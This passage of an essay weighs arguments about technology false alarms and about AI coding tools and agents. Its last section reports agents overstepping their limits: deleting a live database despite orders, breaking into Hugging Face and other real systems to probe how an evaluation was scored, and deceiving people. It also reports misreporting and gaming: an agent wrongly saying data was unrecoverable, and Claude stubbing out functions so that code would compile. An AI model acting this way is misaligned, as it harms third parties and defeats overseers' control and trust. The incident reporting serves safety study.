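P(D) is the estimate before anyone hears an alarm, known as the *prior*. In an invented example, 5% of new technologies are dangerous, and people raise an alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 technologies, that gives:

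| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 570 | 380 | 950 |

Of the 615 technologies that cause alarm, 45 are dangerous, or about 7%. An alarm therefore raises the estimated chance of danger only from 5% to about 7%, so the defenders of the coffee argument are right that alarm alone shouldn't persuade anybody.

In this example 93% of alarms are false, so false alarms would be easy to collect. Even so, an alarm about a new technology slightly raises the estimated chance that it is dangerous. A long history of panics can show that people raise alarms about harmless things more often than the 60% assumed here. If the true figure were 90%, an alarm would not be evidence of danger, and the estimate would stay at 5% rather than fall. With the table's 60%, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate to about 1%, because only 5 of the 385 technologies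 that cause no alarm are dangerous.

Better evidence can change the estimate much more. Suppose some of the engineers who built the technology also warn about it, and they do so in 40% of the dangerous cases that cause alarm and 4% of the harmless ones. That leaves 18 dangerous technologies and about 23 harmless ones, and the estimate rises to 44%. If engineers often exaggerate the danger to attract investors, so that they warn in 20% of the harmless cases instead of 4%, the estimate is only 14%.

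People who call the AI companies' warnings publicity are in effect arguing for something like the 20%. They may be right, but stories about coffee and radio don't help decide it, because coffee merchants didn't warn people about coffee. One of Alexander's readers made a similar point about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers who have warned about the technology. The reader thought the closest parallel was the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it.

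History could still inform our initial estimate of the risk from AI. If nearly all new technologies have turned out harmless, a low estimate is reasonable. But we would need a fair count of past cases to know that, and a collection of stories can't provide one.

### A review of 88 supposed false alarms

The closest thing to a count of false alarms covers health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases for the European Environment Agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In 2001 the agency had published a volume about dangers that governments had ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, government action against a danger that didn't exist, but received no suitable ones.

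Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for cases themselves, searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing people from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Every case on their list had already been called an overreaction. Most came from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation. They then compared each claim with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

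They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if it passed two tests. A government had to have acted against the supposed risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. Only four cases passed. Counting the entries in their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
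| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were a 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease.

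Four false alarms is too low a count for judging the false-alarm argument, which is about fears whether or not a government acts on them. The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary published by Cambridge Network, complained that the review's definition excludes any scare that didn't lead to regulation. It cited the false fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism, which put some parents off vaccinating their children. The complaint is fair, although the commentary wrongly says the review treated the MMR question as undecided. The review listed it as an alarm without regulation and reported that the large studies had found no link.

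Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the four gives 15, or 17% of the list. That figure is rough, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker stopped selling in 1974 after reports of serious infections. Adding the 32 unsettled cases would bring the total to 47, just over half the list.

The 28 real risks are more informative, because critics had cited every one as an overreaction. About a third of the entries on a published list of false alarms may therefore be wrong. Hansen and Tickner admit that the exact share depends on judgement. For instance, they count monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

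Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. Their review can't show that, because it began with a search for alleged overreactions and so contains no matching count of neglected dangers. Nobody has drawn a random sample of alarms, either. Neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can get a prior for AI from the review.

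The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be costly and still hard to call foolish. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, but others thought the vaccine would then reach people too late.

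About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate wasn't obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

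### The cases missing from the record

Lists of past panics mostly contain things people still use, such as coffee, novels and electric light. Leaded petrol seldom appears on them, because it proved poisonous and governments phased it out. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Programmers show the same bias when they remember FORTRAN but forget the CASE tools that firms left unused.

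The bias is worst when the fear is that everyone will die. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, lists predictions since the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation, and notes that civilisation is still here. But suppose that 100 planets each had a 50% chance of destroying themselves. About 50 would survive, and their inhabitants would see only false alarms in their past. They couldn't work out from that record alone how large the risk had been.

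This excuse doesn't work for predicted disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses. Landau-Taylor cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Starvation on that scale didn't happen.

Landau-Taylor gives one of the best versions of the false-alarm argument. He describes a recurring pattern: experts show that a disaster is possible in principle, then campaigners, journalists and novelists claim it will happen within a decade or two. When it doesn't, people drift away after 20 or 30 years without admitting a mistake. He concludes that stories of technological doom have a large audience, so readers should insist on an argument with no missing steps. He doesn't claim that this refutes the fears about AI, and says each prediction must be judged on its technical merits.

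Landau-Taylor's list depends on how much of a warning must come true for him to count it as correct. In the 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through bombing from the air. Landau-Taylor counts this as a failure because the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, and bombing caused only a small share of those deaths. But he credits the interwar writers with foreseeing that cities would be bombed. Baldwin's warning would still have been useful to a family in Dresden, who could have escaped the bombing by moving to the country.

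Landau-Taylor also counts pollution among the failed prophecies, but notes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. Forecasters who said that uncontrolled pollution would do terrible damage weren't proved wrong when governments limited it. A successful warning can later look like a false alarm because the disaster it described didn't happen.

This happened with the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use. Slides by CHE (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that this action avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The estimate comes from comparing the real world with an imagined one in which governments had not acted, so nobody can confirm it by counting patients. Hansen and Tickner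 found the ozone scare on a 1994 list of supposed overreactions.

The year-2000 computer bug is a less clear case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. If a customer rented a car on 30 December 1999 and returned it on 2 January 2000, such a program might subtract 99 from 00 and calculate that she had returned it almost a century before she rented it. Programmers spent years finding and correcting these dates, and little went wrong.

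Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about why the Y2K bug did so little damage. One complained that people now remember it as an embarrassing mistake by experts, when the experts had fixed it. Another had expected serious damage anyway, because he believed that about half of small businesses had done nothing, and he still couldn't explain why so little happened to them. A third suggested that these firms used standard software, which the suppliers had already corrected. These are recollections rather than research, but they are consistent with two conclusions. The repairs probably prevented a great deal of trouble, and the people who insisted in late 1999 that the repairs couldn't work were raising a false alarm.

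The 2025 essay "The Doomers Were Right", by algon33, goes further and argues that many famous warnings now considered false alarms were right. Socrates said that writing would weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone now recites long poems by heart. Textile workers said that machines would take their jobs, and the machines did. The essay accepts that the benefits were larger, at least by modern standards, and that the warnings were often exaggerated. But it argues that the changes people feared often happened, and that later generations didn't mind because they had different values.

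That works well for the textile workers, who would have minded by anybody's standards, but less well for the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, for which the essay gives no evidence. Like the coffee argument, the essay also relies on hand-picked examples, so it can't show how often the doomsayers were right.

### When people see a machine make a mistake

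Some evidence that people overreact to machines comes from experiments. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published studies of what they called *algorithm aversion*. Participants were asked to predict outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

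Later work suggests the effect has limits. The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The findings are compatible, because people who haven't watched a machine fail may well expect too much of it.

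Some alarm about AI could be excessive because an AI deleting a database makes the news, while thousands of uneventful tasks don't. A firm that reads about the deletion may give up a tool that would have served it well. The visibility of failures may also help explain why people are so relaxed about compilers, whose mistakes they almost never see.

But abandoning the model was an error in these experiments because it forecast better, which the researchers knew because they had scored all the forecasts. Nobody has a similar score for AI agents across all the tasks they attempt. An average would also hide the main worry, since an agent that does better than an employee on 999 tasks but wipes out the company's records on the thousandth may not be worth having. Until someone has evidence on both overall performance and severe failures, a manager who stops using agents after a bad failure could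 be showing the same aversion or being prudent.

### Losing and being wrong

"Luddite" is still a way to dismiss such people. NPR reported that the investor David Friedberg called the destruction of jobs by AI a "Luddite idea" and said that events disprove it every day. So far, the payroll data support him on total employment, but young people in the most exposed occupations have fallen behind, for disputed reasons. The label is not evidence for either finding. If a "Luddite idea" means that a machine will take a particular group's work, it was correct about the croppers.

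Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, told NPR that the use of their name as an insult goes back to the prosecutors of the 1810s, who portrayed the machine-breakers as misguided vandals. Business interests found the insult useful and kept using it. Some people have now adopted the name with pride. Students have started Luddite clubs on American campuses, and in June 2026 activists in New York held "The Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media.

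Merchant has a good explanation of why "Luddite" works as an insult: "nobody wants to be associated with a loser". The Luddites did lose, but that doesn't show they were wrong, and people who use the word as an insult tend to treat losing and being wrong as the same thing.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* is mostly careful about this difference. It begins with Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who attacked the printing press in the 1470s. He complained that cheap books were corrupting young girls and that printers were ruining scribes. The authorities ignored him. The moral complaint now sounds absurd, but he was right that printing threatened his trade.

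The Transformer article argues that opponents of new technology usually lose because they are outnumbered. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in a country where up to a million people worked in textiles and everyone bought cloth. In the same way, law students may be furious if AI takes over junior lawyers' work, but most people will just notice lower legal fees. The article predicts a noisy but fruitless backlash. It also says AI could be different, because the workers under threat now include professionals with political influence, and because the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones may never close.

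This is a prediction about power. It would be just as good if every complaint about AI were true, since past winners outvoted or outspent their opponents without having to refute them. Earlier episodes show that winning and being right can come apart in both directions:

| | Opponents lost | Opponents largely won |
|---|---|---|
| The fear was well founded | Croppers and the shearing frame | Scientists and CFCs |
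| The fear was mistaken | Programmers who doubted FORTRAN's speed | Consumers and irradiated food |

Food irradiation is the least familiar of these. Expert committees have repeatedly found irradiated food safe to eat, but Hansen and Tickner report that many observers see consumer resistance as the main reason irradiation isn't common.

Even as a prediction, the article's claim is weaker than its title. It says that hardly any group of workers has blocked a new technology entirely in the long run. Most critics of AI want less than that and may be content with a delay, a tax or a ban on one use. In June 2026, for example, New York was moving closer to a legal pause on new data centres. Transformer itself notes that the more labour a technology could save, the more resistance it is likely to meet.

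## AI coding tools and the comparison with compilers, 2021 to 2026

GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, previewed its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021. Programmers have argued ever since about whether such tools are the compilers of their generation. This debate repeats the early-failure argument, but people can test this version by comparing how coding assistants and compilers work.

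### Why people make the comparison

In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar argued that a language model does a compiler's job one level up, translating English into a language such as C++. He predicted that models would become as reliable as compilers "sooner or later". His later *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* added that programmers had resisted compilers too, and that demand for programmers then grew rapidly.

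Das (2025) objected that AI writes bad code, takes away control and leaves people unable to fix what they don't understand, but noticed that all three objections would have applied to early compilers. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls programmers who at first checked the assembly code their compilers produced and gradually stopped. He thinks the same may happen with AI-written code. Rizvi-Martel (2026), in *Agentic Coding*, also treats resistance to coding agents as a repeat of earlier mistrust.

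Programmers' resistance to AI coding tools does little to support the comparison with compilers. James Martin expected programmers to resist fourth-generation languages too, and firms continued to need programmers. A stronger point in the comparison is that compilers and AI coding tools both let people leave details to the machine.

But a compiler gives programmers guarantees in return for the control they give up, while a request in English comes with no such guarantee. Keles uses the example of malloc, the C function that asks for a block of memory. The programmer no longer decides where the block is, but the language guarantees that it will be at least as big as requested, or that malloc will report that no such block is available.

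### One request written two ways

Suppose a car rental firm wants to remove duplicate customers from its database. In SQL, a programmer might write:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN
  (SELECT MIN(id) FROM customers GROUP BY email);
```

This groups customers by email address, keeps the one with the lowest ID number in each group and deletes the rest. With five customers, it does the following:

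| ID | Name | Email | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann Lee | ann@example.com | Kept |
| 2 | Ann Lee | ann@example.com | Deleted |
| 3 | A. Lee | lee@example.com | Kept |
| 4 | Bo Carr | none | Kept |
| 5 | Cy Dunn | none | Deleted |

The program deletes Cy Dunn, who isn't a duplicate of anybody, because SQL puts everyone without an email address in the same group. That's a bad mistake, but the program's meaning is unambiguous. The rules of SQL determine which rows it deletes, and a programmer who knows those rules can find the error by reading three lines.

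The prompt "remove duplicate customers" leaves at least five choices open:

- Do two records match if they share an email address, or only if the names match too?
- Should the firm keep the oldest record, which has the rental history, or the newest, which has the current address?
- Do bookings attached to a deleted record move to the surviving one or disappear?
- Does a customer with no email address count as a possible duplicate?
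- Does "remove" mean delete for good, or hide so that staff can restore the record?

If each of the five questions has two sensible answers, the prompt fits 32 (2⁵) different programs. Keles admits that people have always given programmers vague requests. He thinks the new danger is that a model can turn a vague request straight into running code, so nobody has to consider the choices. An assistant may ask about some of them first, but it can settle the rest without mentioning them.

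### Randomness and vagueness

Critics of the comparison usually object that compilers are deterministic and language models aren't. A model writes by repeatedly picking the next piece of text at random, with some possibilities more probable than others. Suppose a prompt has a 60% chance of producing a program that matches customers by email address and a 40% chance of producing one that matches them by name. If ten people send that prompt, about six will get the first kind of program and about four will get the second.

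Programmers can reduce this randomness with a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much the choices vary. At zero, the model takes the most likely option each time, so in this example all ten people would get the email version. O'Reilly notes that this works only while the prompt and the model stay the same, and vendors keep updating their models.

A simpler remedy is to keep the generated code. Once the model has written the SQL, the database will follow the same rules every time, and nobody needs to send the prompt again. Das sees a difference from compilers in how programmers fix bugs. A programmer who finds a bug in a compiled program corrects the source and recompiles it, but one who uses AI usually corrects the generated code and throws the prompt away, which is like editing a compiler's machine instructions by hand.

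Neither remedy fixes vague instructions. A model that always matches by email address is repeatable, but the firm may have wanted something else. Keles points out that even a model that never invented anything and always produced a plausible program would still have to guess. Determinism therefore matters less than many critics of the comparison suppose. The larger difference is that a compiler's input has a fixed meaning.

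Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unpredictable parts. His examples include caches, which keep copies of data for faster access, and garbage collection, which frees unused memory at unpredictable moments. This answers the objection about randomness fairly well. But a working cache may vary in speed and still return the right value, and engineers can build around its unpredictability because they know what that value is. For an instruction such as "remove duplicate customers", someone must first decide what the right result is.

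### Repairing the tool

In *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025), Pike argues that a compiler must fail far less than once in a billion runs, and that people would call a compiler broken if it ever produced bad code. By that definition every major compiler is broken, since researchers keep finding miscompilations in GCC and LLVM. Pike was also arguing against replacing compilers with language models, whereas coding assistants mostly write source code that an ordinary compiler then translates.

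Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that compilers have bugs but distinguishes them from language model errors by whether they can be reliably fixed. Developers can find a compiler bug, fix it for everyone and keep it fixed, whereas nobody can yet find the numbers inside a language model that made it delete Cy Dunn, let alone change them without disturbing something else.

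A programmer can correct the firm's SQL and keep a test for it, but this repairs only one program. The next firm to send the same prompt may get the same mistake. The vendor can train a better model, which may make the mistake rarer for everybody. But unlike LLVM's developers after they had corrected a faulty comparison, the vendor can't promise that the mistake is gone.

### Tests, types and proofs

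The best reply to these objections is that it doesn't matter who or what wrote a program if people can check it. Haldar recommends detailed specifications, tests and feedback. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies of language models used for compiler work. It similarly says that whenever a model changes code directly, a separate process must confirm that the result is correct.

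There are several ways to do that:

- A *test* runs the program on a known case. Given the five customers above, a test could require that Cy Dunn is still there afterwards.
- A *type system* lets the compiler reject whole classes of mistake before the program runs. It might stop a programmer from using a booking number where the program needs a customer number, for instance.
- A *proof* covers every possible input. It could show that the program never deletes a customer whose email address is missing.

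These checks work equally well on code from a person or a model, but they all need someone to state what the program should do. The test above catches the mistake only if its author thought to include two customers without email addresses. If the same model writes the program and the tests from the same vague prompt, it may build the same wrong guess into both.

Checking brings back the work that the prompt seemed to save. Parnas and Brooks made a similar point about the code generators of the 1980s. Keles is more hopeful and concludes that people who can specify a program exactly may soon be able to get it built. Dash's version of programming without reading code also demands careful work, because it requires written specifications, automated tests and human testing by a named person who is accountable for the result.

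### Translating Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did it:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
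2. He tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448.
3. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
4. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which Claude worked through.
5. Claude went on fixing faults until Bun's existing tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

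The translation covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though he says he would never have given them the time.

This job was unusually well specified. The Zig program already defined what the Rust program should do, and the tests worked on either version because they were written in TypeScript. On one system they made almost 1.4 million separate checks. A firm that asks for a new booking system has no correct older version to compare it with and no such set of tests.

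Even so, 19 known faults got through, or about one for every 28,000 lines. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. One came from confusing two commands that look almost identical. Zig's `assert` runs the instruction inside it in every version of a program, whereas Rust removes `debug_assert!` and anything inside it from the released version. In Bun, that instruction added a file to a list, so the feature worked in debugging versions but failed for some users. Another fault arose because Claude left a temporary figure of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

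Sumner had some success fixing the process instead of each mistake. Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and justifying its workarounds in long comments. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. This fix is closer to fixing a compiler than Eline's argument suggests, but it helped only one project, and Sumner could tell whether it had worked only by watching.

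He has a stake in the story, since Anthropic owns Bun and gave him one of its models to use before release. Some of his account can be checked. He says Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found signs of an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of the tool. This confirms that Anthropic trusts the translation enough to ship it, but not that the translation has no more faults.

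### Whether the tools save time

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of whether coding assistants save time. Experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), the developers believed AI had made them faster.

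That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the 10 returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls the data unreliable, though some people have cited the first result as proof of an 18% boost.

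Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. In a hypothetical example, a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If he submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

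METR therefore thinks the real time saving is probably larger than its figures show. That seems likely, and it fits the early-failure argument, since a tool that slowed experts down in early 2025 was probably speeding them up a year later. But developers' enthusiasm isn't good evidence of how much time the tools save, because they were also pleased with the tools that had slowed them down.

### More code and fewer readers

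Large records of ordinary work avoid METR's problem but have others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company counted *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

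The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. The study attributes only part of this increase to AI. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates of roughly 14% and 18% for the average developer who adopted AI, and neither was clearly different from zero.

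Padding doesn't seem to explain the increase, because pull requests typically grew from 35 lines to 61 and more of them added features or fixed bugs. The gains were also larger the longer people had used the tools, as Kemerer expected of CASE tools in 1992. But the researchers couldn't tell whether newer models did better than older ones, because they found as big a jump in a month with no model release as in the months with releases.

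The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle as before.

Programmers stopped reading assembly code after learning, over years, that they could mostly trust compilers. People at this company were reading less because there was too much to read. Dash's prediction may be coming true before anyone has established that it's safe.

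Results from other projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how colleagues treat the result. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review.

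The drop in review at He's company didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that *reverted*, or undid, an earlier change stayed about flat, which counts against the fear that AI would flood the company with broken code. But it doesn't show that the tools are becoming more dependable, which the early-failure argument requires. Reverts per developer still rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, and how many customers lose a booking depends on the number of faults rather than the rate. He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts misses many defects.

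Security flaws are especially easy to miss this way. The Android apps that accepted any certificate worked normally, so nobody had an obvious reason to undo the change. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete code in 89 situations that invited known security mistakes, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot was new then, and the situations were deliberately difficult, so the figure is weak evidence about the tools of 2026. He's data don't record vulnerabilities, so they can't provide a newer figure.

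### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at whether the extra code turns into extra software. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

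| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140%, and the second brought it to 180%. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the tools are improving with each generation, though commits measure how much developers produce, not how often the code is wrong.

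Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI's output and human effort have an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with code and human work given equal weight, the formula is:

Output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³]^(−1/3)

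The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Code, human work and output all start at 1. If AI doubles the code and people do the same work as before, output rises to about 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it to only about 1.26. A firm could get much more from AI only by giving people less to do at the later stages, and skipping review is one way to do that.

Three of four app marketplaces gained new apps faster from mid-2025, but customers' total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that firms write for their own use, which might save those firms money.

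### What learners miss

Petzold had no experiment to support his worry about code completion. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on coding assistants. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and then took a quiz. The trial tested, in part, whether AI made them faster, and on average it made no significant difference.

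In *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), engineers who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though news reports often call it "17% lower". The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The paper was published by Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no obvious reason to want this result.

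How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The trial was also small and tested people soon after a short exercise. It shows that people using the assistant learned less about one library, but not that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

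A better AI assistant wouldn't necessarily help programmers learn to debug, since they would have even less reason to work things out for themselves. Compilers had a similar effect on assembly language. Few new programmers now learn it, and hardly anyone minds because they so rarely need it. But people will still need to know how to debug as long as AI-written programs go wrong in ways that somebody has to find. A junior programmer who has always let the assistant write the SQL may have trouble explaining why someone's record is missing from the firm's database.

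## AI agents that act on their own, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent may write SQL, run it and go on to the next step before anyone has read the code. Critics of comparing agents with older tools therefore object that a compiler never chooses what to act on.

### The autonomy objection

A compiler can only choose among translations of the same program, so the worst it can do is translate wrongly, though the FORTRAN compiler's choices sometimes surprised its developers. An agent with a goal also chooses which files, machines and people to act on, and nobody has listed its options beforehand.

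Agents can therefore fail in two different ways. Suppose a car rental firm tells an agent to make its late-fee program pass a set of tests. The agent might make an ordinary error, such as getting the arithmetic wrong. It might also overreach, which means pursuing its goal by means that nobody authorised, such as breaking into a rival's server and copying a program that works.

The early-failure argument works well for errors, which should become rarer as models improve, but less well for overreach. A more capable model has more ways to overreach, since an agent that lacks the skill to break into a server won't do it, however badly people supervise it. Whether the model uses them depends on how its developers trained it and what its environment allows.

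### What the agents did

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating live databases from the ones used in development. This change protected only Replit's customers. Nine months later, a different company's agent deleted PocketOS's database.

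The break-in at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

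OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

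Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Its staff still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services.

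Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day. By then agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's research clusters. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signs.

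The models write out their reasoning as they work. This record may be incomplete, but it is better evidence of why they did something than a confession afterwards. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. Other agents that saw the same message board called the attack unethical and refused to take part, so these agents could have acted differently.

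Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what the company found when OpenAI's news prompted it to check its own tests. In six of 141,006 runs, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Three organisations were the main victims. Claude took credentials from one and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another case, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and began notifying the victims four days later. Neither of the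 two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had incidents that month while comparing seven models over 122 runs on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI counts 19 events in which agents went beyond the simulation, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Some of the agents tried to deceive real people.

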